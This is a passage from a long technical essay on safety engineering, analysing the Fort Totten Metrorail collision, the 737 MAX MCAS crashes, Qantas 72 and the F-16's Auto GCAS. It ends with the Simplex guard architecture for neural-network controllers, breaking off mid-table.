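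Investigators interviewed five technicians and one supervisor, none of whom knew about the 2005 bulletin. The form for recording tests had boxes only for the two ends of the circuit. The leader of the crew that fitted the new device said she chose to use three shunts, but the NTSB doubted that any of them was in the middle. The circuit passed when another crew tested it the next day with a single shunt.

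WMATA had also written software to search its records for lost trains. The program flagged any circuit that read as clear less than three seconds after the next one read as occupied, too soon for even a short train to have left. Its developers recommended running it once a month, but WMATA could find no record that anyone did. A monthly run would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the collision. It could still have caught older faults like the one at Rosslyn, where records showed the circuit losing trains intermittently from 1988, the earliest year available.

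The Fort Totten circuit had shown a more visible sign of trouble for 18 months. It flickered between clear and occupied when no train was there, which technicians call "bobbing". The installation crew reported this, and WMATA opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. "The mentality now is move trains," the crew's supervisor told investigators. Falsely reporting a train is a safe error, so people treated bobbing as a nuisance, much as the staff in Chicago had treated the Therac-20's blown fuses. WMATA had scheduled the replacement of the transmitter and receiver modules for the week of the accident.

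### What the fault model left out

Railway engineers call a dangerous failure like this one a *wrong-side failure*. The track circuit was fail-safe for the failures in its F, roughly those that remove the signal. Parasitic oscillation supplied a signal, so the guarantee did not cover it. The trusted part included the receiver and whatever kept stray signals out of it, such as the metal rack, which probably nobody thought of as a safety component.

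The track circuit's pulsing tone gave little protection against the bursts, because the tone itself drove them and so they had the right rhythm. The transmitter and receiver were close together and shared a power supply. A bomb's strong link relies on the same principle, opening only to an unusual pattern, but nothing inside the bomb stores that pattern.

It is less clear whether the designers should have foreseen this. Amplifiers of this type are known to oscillate, and the manufacturer had seen continuous oscillation, which it considered harmless. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had tested the modules for pulsed oscillation when they were made or installed. The fault tree for train collisions that WMATA commissioned in 1980 left out failures in the train control components, just as AECL's left out software errors.

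The investigation also found other ways for n to rise. Ripples worn into the rails can cause sparks whose electrical noise imitates the signal, although WMATA's engineers considered this harmless because the noise stops when the train does. Corroded telephone lines beside the track also carried the faulty circuit's tone, but too weakly to matter. When WMATA tested 1,482 circuits in late 2009, it found oscillation similar to Fort Totten's reaching the receivers of 82, eight of them strongly enough to need correction.

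The NTSB recommended a safety analysis covering "all foreseeable failures" that could let trains get too close. Such an analysis would have greatly improved on the 1980 fault tree, but it extends F only to failures that somebody thinks of. Blocking the stray signal's path is more general. The manufacturer, Alstom, demonstrated insulating blocks that did this. They work whatever is causing the oscillation, but they don't stop a signal that takes another route.

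### A check for trains that vanish

Arguably, preventing this accident did not require understanding parasitic oscillation. Trains do not vanish, so if a section goes from occupied to clear and no train appears in the next one, something is wrong. A separate check could keep the section closed until somebody finds the cause. Like the original track circuit, this check would cover many failures without anyone having to list them.

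I think this reply is right about Fort Totten, because the control centre's computer was already receiving the necessary data. Just before train 112 began to move, the computer raised an alarm because train 214 had left one section without appearing in the next. The alarm misidentified the circuit that train 214 had just left as the one wrongly reading clear. But the computer was also programmed to delete, without an alarm, any train that disappeared for 30 seconds, because bobbing circuits created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week. So it removed train 214 from the screen about half a minute before the impact.

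Even then, Train 112 had time to stop. It was about 560 metres away, and its ordinary brakes had just brought it to a halt in about 22 seconds. A 22-second stop from 55 mph, braking at a steady rate, covers about 270 metres. The check would have had to cut the speed command automatically, since controllers could hardly have noticed the problem and radioed the operator in time.

False alarms are the main difficulty. The computer was already producing about 3,000 alarms a week, or roughly 18 an hour, for circuits that wrongly read as clear, and another 5,000 a week for circuits that wrongly read as occupied. If every false-clear alarm had stopped a train, the railway could hardly have run. But about 100 of the 3,000 circuits caused most of these alarms, so repairing them could have made the check much more practical for WMATA.

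A check that uses the same track circuits is also only partly independent. If the next circuit bobbed at the wrong moment, the missing train would appear to have moved on, and the check might reopen the section. Having trains report their own positions by some other means would avoid this problem, but would add equipment that could also fail. Either check would make F larger but still incomplete.

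Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged WMATA to analyse its track data in real time and generate alerts that would stop or slow trains. WMATA replied that no commercial product could do this and began developing one. Meanwhile, its engineers checked the records twice a day for lost trains. By 2010 WMATA was considering whether to let the alarm cut speed commands, a change that would require extensive design and testing.

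### The return of automatic operation

The NTSB also told WMATA to remove every track circuit module of the generation that had failed, test the others regularly, and make sure technicians received and understood safety bulletins. WMATA switched all its trains to manual driving after the accident, but this did not address the cause, because manually driven trains depended on the same track circuits for their speed limits. Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* notes that investigators ultimately did not blame automatic operation, but WMATA kept automatic operation off while it dealt with other safety problems.

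Before bringing back automatic operation, WMATA replaced older track circuits with a more reliable model, according to Railway Gazette. Operators stay in the cab, and they drive manually in bad weather or when people are working on the track. WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* cites a 2022 peer review that found automatic operation would make the system safer.

Oversight had also changed since 2009, when the committee that oversaw Metrorail's safety could not make or enforce rules. By 2024 WMATA needed the agreement of an independent regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which approved the Red Line's return to automatic operation after what WMSC (2025) calls an in-depth review. When trains began overshooting their stopping points at stations, WMATA introduced countermeasures. WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) describes how inspectors visited a training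 class unannounced to check whether those countermeasures were in place. Such a visit after 2005 might have revealed that technicians did not know about the new shunt test. WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) reports that the regulator delayed the expansion in April 2025 because of the overruns, then approved it in May.

According to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, automatic train operation returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, the Green and Yellow Lines on 23 May 2025, and the remaining lines on 15 June. Two days before the last of these dates, WMATA announced in *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) that trains in automatic mode had had no safety issues since December. Six months is a short time to find a fault like this one, given that the Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains for more than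 16 years before the near-collisions exposed the fault.

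## Flight-control protections that pushed aircraft down

A track circuit that wrongly reports a train stops traffic, which is safe, but an aircraft's stall protection has no equally safe way to be wrong. A wing *stalls*, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and lowering the nose corrects this. The aircraft may fall if the protection does nothing in a real stall, and the protection can fly the aircraft into the ground if it lowers the nose in normal flight. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed this way in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from a single sensor. In 2008 an Airbus A330 with three sensors also dived because of false readings, injuring at least 119 people.

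### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains that these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in tight turns and close to a stall. Pilots rarely fly in these conditions, but Boeing still had to meet the rule, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, known as the *angle of attack*, got too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older 737 that pilots would need no simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport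 safety committee.

A vane on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, and the aircraft has two flight control computers. But only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it used only the vane on its own side.

Each activation moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. A pilot could stop it by pressing the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS. If the vane still read high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again from wherever the stabilizer was.

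Boeing assumed that pilots would fully reverse the trim after each MCAS activation. If they reversed only part of it, the rest accumulated. The stabilizer can move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach its limit. A component's *authority* is how far it can move the controls, and Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that repeated activation gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority.

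On other 737s, pulling back on the column cuts off any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing had to disable this cutoff whenever MCAS was active. The cutoff would have stopped the movement even if the pilots had no idea why the nose was dropping.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left vane of a nearly new Lion Air 737 MAX that had been showing faulty speeds and altitudes. The replacement, a repaired unit, read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT thinks the repair shop most likely introduced the error. A wrongly set switch on the shop's test equipment could cause such an error and hide it from the final check. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer recorded no results, and investigators could not establish that the test was adequate.

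On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 12 activations over 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and flew on safely, trimming by hand. In the log, they reported that speed and altitude readings disagreed, but didn't mention the stall warning or the stabilizer.

A different crew took off at 6:20 the next morning. As the nose lifted, the stall warning began to shake the captain's control column and continued for most of the flight. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off. But the manuals didn't mention MCAS, and the crew retracted the flaps about two and a half minutes later.

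Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain trimmed the nose back up each time. He had to hold the switch longer than MCAS had been active. In one cycle, MCAS reduced the trim by 1.5 units in six seconds, and he needed about eight seconds to restore it. Meanwhile the first officer answered the radio and worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not address the problem.

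The captain then handed over control without mentioning the constant trimming. He had kept the trim above 5 units for most of this time. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and zero is the limit.

| Time (am) | MCAS, nose down | Trim afterwards | First officer, nose up | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second | Not stated |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 5 seconds | 29 kg |
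| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds | 37 kg |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | 42 kg |
| 6:31:53 | Until the recording stopped | | | |

The pull reached about 47 kg, against a regulatory limit of 34, and the aircraft still descended. All 189 people aboard died.

KNKT identifies three responses that would have worked: trimming fully after every MCAS activation, switching off the trim motor, or not touching the trim switches. The last would have worked because MCAS reset only when a pilot used the switches. The first officer's brief corrections therefore allowed MCAS to start again without undoing the trim it had already applied.

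Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a revised emergency procedure. It had concluded from the aircraft's flight on the evening before the crash that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem. But only one of the two crews had done so, and it had the advantage of a captain who knew about the new vane and other off-duty pilots aboard to help.

On 10 March 2019, the left vane of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the crew found MCAS increasingly hard, and eventually impossible, to oppose. All 157 people aboard died, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted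 terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2023) objected to several of their findings and thought the investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. The NTSB has a point, but human performance mattered so much because the design relied on pilots to stop MCAS.

### A safety rating that depended on the pilots

US certification guidance sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum rate for each class. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "hazardous" failure is one in ten million, and for a "catastrophic" failure, one in a billion. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so it did not have to draw a fault tree or use a second sensor. KNKT estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours before the Lion Air crash, so the limit for a major failure would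 have allowed about five false activations.

In line with FAA guidance, the rating assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but he didn't use the trim switches until ten seconds into the first activation and eight seconds into the next.

When Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, engineers moved the stabilizer without simulating the failed vane that might cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the distraction of a shaking control column or conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing's engineers and pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

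During development, Boeing also raised MCAS's limit on stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in 2016 to improve handling at low speed. It reviewed the severity rating and left it unchanged. Boeing did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the larger limit.

The pilots also lacked an alert that should have appeared when the two vanes disagreed. Boeing had intended it to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

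The vanes were fairly reliable. Boeing counted 25 activations of the stall warning, mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one in ten million hours, which is close to the limit for a hazardous failure but a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic one. The rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe also applies however rare the fault is. If Boeing had correctly classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one vane.

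In the terms used earlier, Boeing's F included a false activation followed by a full correction, but not a false activation followed by a partial correction. The trusted part consisted of one vane, the workshop that calibrated it, and two pilots who had never heard of MCAS. KNKT concluded that MCAS was "not a fail-safe design".

The NTSB recommended changing how certification handles assumptions about pilots' responses. Four years after the second crash, a US Department of Transportation review found that the FAA still lacked quantifiable data on human factors (Airlinerwatch, 2023).

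### Qantas 72

The Airbus A330 that flew as Qantas flight 72 had three units that measured angle of attack, speed, altitude and other quantities. On 7 October 2008, it was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard when one unit began sending *spikes*, brief and badly wrong values. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), concludes that the unit had probably put the label of one quantity on the value of another, such as labelling an altitude as an angle.

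Two minutes later the flight control computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, dropped 650 feet and threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A milder dive followed within three minutes. Twelve people were seriously injured and another 39 needed hospital treatment. The crew landed at Learmonth, a remote airport in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first dive.

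The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers always had enough correct information to reject the spikes. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed significantly from the other two units, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But, as FlightGlobal explains, they treated a spike as valid if it was present just after the 1.2 seconds ended. The table shows the sequence with invented numbers.

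| Time | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2° | 2° | 2° |
| First spike | 50° | 2° | 2°, held from before |
| Between spikes | 2° | 2° | 2°, still held |
| Second spike, just after 1.2 seconds | 50° | 2° | 26°, the average of units 1 and 2 |

Had the angle really been 26 degrees, the aircraft would have been deep in a stall and lowering the nose would have been the right response. A fourth or fifth unit would not have helped if the computers still averaged the first two. Using the median of the three readings would have given 2 degrees at every step, because one wrong unit cannot move the median outside the range of the other two. As on Ariane 5, the spare hardware worked and the fault was in the software's rule for handling errors.

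Airbus had introduced this flaw while correcting another. *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, which quotes the Australian report, explains that engineers redesigned the original filter after flight tests before certification exposed a problem with it. Their safety assessment identified the danger that a false high angle of attack could pitch the aircraft down, but not that this flaw could produce such a reading. Peer reviews, simulations and tests did not reveal the flaw either.

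The flaw was extremely unlikely to show up in testing. This type of unit produced such spikes on only three known occasions in 128 million hours of use, and they made the aircraft dive only on Qantas 72. The ATSB never established what triggered them. It thought the trigger was unlikely to be a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature or interference from a nearby naval radio station, and it had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip.

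One dive in 28 million flight hours is within the limit for a hazardous failure, and the ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely. *Airbus Alpha protect details* (2010), a pilots' forum thread, quotes an analysis that described the first dive as close to the worst case, with two separate protections acting together. The nose-down command also ended within two seconds, whereas the stabilizer stayed where each MCAS activation had moved it.

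Many of the injuries were avoidable even with the faulty filter. At least 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and injuries were much more common and more severe among people who were unbelted or standing. Seat belts limit the harm whatever causes the dive, but only if passengers fasten them.

### Better data or less authority

Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added checks on whether the three units agreed, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. All of Qantas's A330s had new software by November 2009. The unit's manufacturer also improved its self-tests to make such spikes easier to detect. These changes add a newly discovered failure to F and should prevent a repeat of the same accident, but some other error in the data could still get through.

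Boeing made a similar change and also limited what MCAS could do. The FAA describes the three main parts of the redesign:

- *Comparison:* if the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.
- *One activation:* MCAS can move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. The pilots' trim switches pause it but no longer reset it. It can act again only after the angle has fallen.
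- *Limited authority:* the software compares the stabilizer's position with where it was when MCAS first activated. MCAS shuts off before the difference becomes too large for the pilots to fly level using the column alone.

Boeing's *737 Updates* summarises the last change as a promise that MCAS will never make an input larger than the pilot can counteract with the column. Any of the three changes would probably have been enough to prevent the Lion Air 610 crash. The left vane was already reading high when the flaps came up, and the new software activates MCAS only if the angle then rises from low to high.

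The comparison and the limits protect against different failures, as the table shows.

| What goes wrong | Comparison of the vanes | Limits on MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| One vane reads far too high | Switches MCAS off | Not needed |
| Both vanes read too high by the same amount | Detects nothing | Keep the aircraft controllable |
| One vane's circuit fails, then the other vane reads too high | Not in use | Keep the aircraft controllable |

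The second row is a common-cause failure. If the repair shop had calibrated both of the aircraft's vanes with the switch in the wrong position, both could have given the same wrong reading. The failure in the third row is possible because MCAS keeps working on the remaining vane when the computer detects an electrical fault in the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and notes that MCAS would make only one movement if it happened.

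Adding sensors makes a false command less likely, while limiting the system's authority bounds the harm it can do regardless of the vane readings, much as the steel block did for the robot arm.

But Boeing's limit is software, and a programming error could defeat it. Each flight control computer now checks the other's stabilizer commands and can block them, which protects against a faulty chip in one computer. The standby computer makes this check using the same input data as the active one. If both also run the same program, as seems likely, an error in it would give both the same wrong answer. The trusted part therefore includes that program, the measurement of the stabilizer's position, and a pilot who pulls back when the nose drops. Pulling back still demands much less of the pilot than recognising an unfamiliar malfunction and remembering the right switches. The FAA required that safe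 flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

### Whether a weaker protection allows more stalls

Limiting a protection's authority so that pilots can always overpower it also lets them overpower it in a real stall, when they may be confused enough to pull the wrong way.

For the 737 MAX, this drawback is small. The new MCAS activates at the same angles as before and can still move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. Boeing and the FAA found in tests that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall met the rules with or without it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* calls MCAS good to have but unnecessary for flying the aircraft, and remarks on how little Boeing had to change to make a false activation harmless. If the vanes disagree, the column feels too light near a stall for the rest of the flight, but this matters only if the aircraft comes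 close to a stall on that flight.

The old version would have had to prevent a great many crashes to justify its extra authority. The first crash came after roughly 500,000 flight hours. If 737s without MCAS had stalled and crashed that often, there would have been about 480 such crashes in the 240 million hours that Boeing reviewed, and there was nothing close to that number. (Older 737s handle better near a stall, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.)

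The objection is much stronger for the A330, whose computers can overrule the pilot to keep the aircraft out of a stall. Reducing that power enough to make a false command harmless might also make the protection too weak to stop a real stall. At full strength, the protection is known to have caused one dive in 28 million flight hours, with no deaths. Preventing even one fatal stall in that time would justify keeping it at full strength. Nobody can count the stalls it has prevented, but one in 28 million hours is a low threshold, so Airbus was probably right to correct the filter and leave the protection's authority unchanged.

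## A simple guard over a complex controller: the F-16's ground collision system

Like the A330, the US Air Force's F-16 fighter has a protection that can overrule its pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. False MCAS activations led to two fatal airliner crashes, whereas the Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving 15 aircraft.

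The unsafe action is flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which aviators call *controlled flight into terrain*. F-16s crashed this way 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to Fabara, who writes for an Air Force test wing. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

Some of these pilots could not have responded to a warning. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout. The blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A jet descending at 200 metres per second loses more than five kilometres in those 27 seconds. Other pilots are conscious but disoriented, and may feel level while diving upside down. The F-16 had six different manual warnings before Auto GCAS,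 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but pilots still flew into the ground.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS fits the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on dangerous machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes its three parts. A complex controller does the job well but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A simple backup controller does the job less well, or only stops the machine, but engineers understand it thoroughly. A guard monitors the system and decides which controller is in charge. On an F-16, the complex controller is the pilot, and the backup is a program that performs one manoeuvre.

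The guard has to act before the system reaches an unsafe state, while the backup can still recover. Engineers therefore look for a set of states S that contains no unsafe state and is *invariant* under the backup controller, meaning that once the system is in S, it never leaves while the backup is in charge.

Before each step, the guard predicts where the complex controller's command would take the system. If the system would stay in S, the guard lets the command through. If the system might leave S, the guard switches to the backup instead, while the system is still in S.

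If the system is in S, either the guard lets through a command that keeps it there for the next step, or the backup takes over and keeps it there. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a system that starts in S never reaches an unsafe state. This argument assumes nothing about the complex controller, so F includes anything it might do. The controller could be an unconscious pilot, a program full of bugs or a neural network. The trusted part is the guard, the backup, the sensors and actuators they use, and the model that predicts the next step.

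Engineers often describe S with a *barrier function* h, a number that is positive inside S, zero at its edge and negative outside. The system stays in S if every command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to how much of it is left, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. For this to be useful, some available command must satisfy the condition at every point in S. A guard can then adjust a bad command just enough to satisfy it, instead of handing over to the backup completely.

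### A vehicle that needs 42 metres to stop

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. Its brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow it by at least 5 m/s². The distance it needs is

20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres.

Here h is the gap to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop, and S contains every combination of speed and gap for which h is at least zero. Once the brakes take hold, the gap and the remaining braking distance shrink together, so h does not fall. S is therefore invariant under braking.

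If the guard checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks. At a gap of 43 metres it could still stop, but by the next check the gap would be 41 metres, which is too short. The guard therefore has to brake at 43 metres. To work whatever the controller does, the guard should also allow for acceleration while the brakes are responding. If the engine can add 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 43.2 metres to stop instead of 42.

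Now suppose the ground is wet and the brakes give only 3 m/s². The vehicle needs

2 + 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 69 metres.

If the guard brakes at 42 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 46 km/h. The sensor measured the gap correctly, the guard followed its rule and the brakes responded on time, but the guarantee relied on a braking rate that was not possible on that road.

The designers could always assume braking at 3 m/s². The vehicle would then have to keep 69 metres of clear road ahead at 20 m/s, or slow to about 15.6 m/s if it had only 42 metres. Most of that caution would be unnecessary on dry ground. They could instead have the vehicle measure its grip, but then the guarantee would also depend on that measurement.

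*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard of this kind built for an automated delivery vehicle. The guard calculates a zone around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle and braking path, and adds a fixed buffer. If LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, detects an obstacle in the zone, the guard can trigger an emergency stop, after which only a human safety driver can release the brake.

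### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Auto GCAS solves a similar problem in three dimensions. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery and compares that path with the ground below. When the recovery path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

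A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. If an aircraft dives at angle θ and speed v, and pulls up at n times gravity without changing speed, it loses

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

metres before it is level. At 200 m/s in a 45-degree dive, a 5g pull takes about 290 metres. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 140, so the system has to act at about 430 metres above flat ground. If the aircraft could manage only 4g, it would need about 520 metres. A guard that wrongly assumed 5g would then start the recovery 90 metres too late, which is the same kind of mistake as assuming dry ground for the braking vehicle.

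In order of priority, the designers required the system to do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and the F-16 fleet needs a rescue only once or twice a year. A system that pulled up without good reason could hurt somebody on any flight, for example by climbing into another aircraft in formation, and pilots would learn to distrust it.

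Waiting until the last instant meets the second requirement, because a competent pilot will nearly always have pulled up by then. But it leaves less room for errors in the map, the aircraft's position or its expected performance. A larger buffer would allow for more of these errors but cause more unnecessary takeovers.

The pilot can also override the system, which protects against a false takeover but weakens the guarantee. Unless the pilot is unconscious, the guarantee depends partly on the pilot leaving the system alone, and a disoriented pilot might override it.

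### Tests, rescues and crashes

Engineers finished the main tests in the autumn of 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the arithmetic used earlier for test hours, this supports a claim that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 emergencies like those in the tests. That is quite good for a system the fleet needs only once or twice a year, because it would fail less than once in 250 years.

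The pull-ups provide much less evidence about false takeovers, which could happen at any moment of normal flight. Butler and Finelli's argument implies that the Air Force needs many hours of ordinary flying to show that false takeovers are rare.

Auto GCAS entered service in late 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one of its first rescues, it recovered an aircraft just over 500 feet above the ground. Less than two months later, it saved a pilot training over the Mediterranean. In 2016, a student pilot from the Arizona Air National Guard's training squadron blacked out during a hard manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began the recovery, then the pilot woke up and pulled harder. He and his instructor later visited the squadron that had tested the system, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

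The latest official count is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. Lockheed Martin says the system saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. The F-22 has one seat, so the total is probably 16 pilots.

Nobody can be certain that each of these aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but the number of rescues is plausible. F-16s flew into the ground about 2.6 times a year between 1992 and 2004. The 12 F-16 rescues work out to about 1.6 a year, on a fleet of more than 600 equipped aircraft in 2016. The system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, according to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The rescues alone could not establish such a high figure, because even with no failures in service, 12 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

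Several crashes show the limits of its coverage:

- In 2001 Major Aaron George and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their jet flew into the ground. A squadron commander later said that Auto GCAS could have saved them, but the jet didn't have it.
- Two F-16 pilots died in accidents around the time the system entered service, when the Air Force had only begun to install it. The pilot it saved over the Mediterranean had known both of them, and thought the system might have prevented their deaths.
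- In 2023 an F-16 crashed in a field in South Korea after partially losing power, as Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports. Auto GCAS is designed for undamaged aircraft, and its recovery depends on systems that a power failure may disable.

The system also can't avoid an obstacle missing from its map, such as a new mast. The map doesn't show other aircraft either, so Lockheed Martin and the government developed a separate system to prevent midair collisions.

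The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and the US Navy is now adopting its own version. The Navy's Super Hornets already warn pilots about terrain but leave the recovery to them. In tests, the new system took control of an older F/A-18 Hornet and pulled it to a safe altitude (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). Super Hornets and Growlers will get it next, according to Aviation Week. In December 2026, Israel's defence ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit the country's F-16s with a similar takeover system (Maariv, *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*).

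### A neural network in place of the pilot

The Simplex argument works as well for a neural network as for a pilot. Nesti and colleagues treat networks as "untrustworthy by definition" and do not try to prove anything about them. Instead, they divided a single chip into two isolated virtual computers. One runs the network under Linux and can only send suggestions to the other, which runs the guard and the backup, reads the safety sensors and drives the motors.

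They first tested this on a *Furuta pendulum*, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm, which falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. Let x be the pole's and arm's angles and speeds, measured from the balanced position. The researchers calculated a matrix P such that the backup can restore balance from any state with

xᵀPx < 1.

This quantity is an index of danger. It is zero when the pole is balanced, and the guard switches to the backup when it reaches 1. The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, so that control doesn't keep switching between the two. When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The guard switched to the backup, which restored the balance. The guard then returned control to the network.

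The guard also detects late commands, because even a correct command is useless once the pole has fallen. The controller runs every 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured complete cycles took 3.976 milliseconds, which left a margin of less than 1%.

But the guarantee requires the guard to predict where the next command will take the pendulum, and the researchers' guard checks only where the pendulum is now. In principle, one bad command could move the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one between checks. The researchers acknowledge this but say that the chip had little time to spare and that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. They also varied the numbers in their model by 5% and found no state that the guard wrongly considered recoverable. This is decent evidence that the recoverable region is conservative, but it means the pendulum's safety depends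 partly on testing and not entirely on the Simplex argument.

The second test used a small wheeled rover in a laboratory corridor. A network steered the rover using three distances measured by a LiDAR, and the guard used the same distances to define three zones. The guard limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a human acknowledged the stop.

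| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Driving towards a wall at about 3 m/s, the rover's top speed | Stopped without a collision |
| Throwing a cardboard box in front of the rover | Guard ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Doubling the network's speed commands, to imitate a cyberattack | Finished the course, weaving, while the guard limited its speed |

The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. A more slippery floor would presumably need larger zones, as wet ground does.

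They also made the side zones smaller than full speed would require, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this acceptable because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. But that limit was part of the network, which they had declared untrustworthy, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover got through the attack without a collision, but a single course at 2 m/s is little evidence of what would happen at 3 m/s. The guard could easily enforce the limit itself, on the trusted side of the chip.

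### Which aviation designs survive a learned component

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether common aircraft designs still work when one part is a neural network. Aviation rules assign each function a level from A to E, and level A, for the most critical functions, requires the most rigorous development. Designers traditionally save effort by building a simple monitor to level A and the complex part it checks only to level C.

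| Design | How it handles errors by the learned part | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Has no separate protection | Nobody has an accepted way to measure the network's failure rate |
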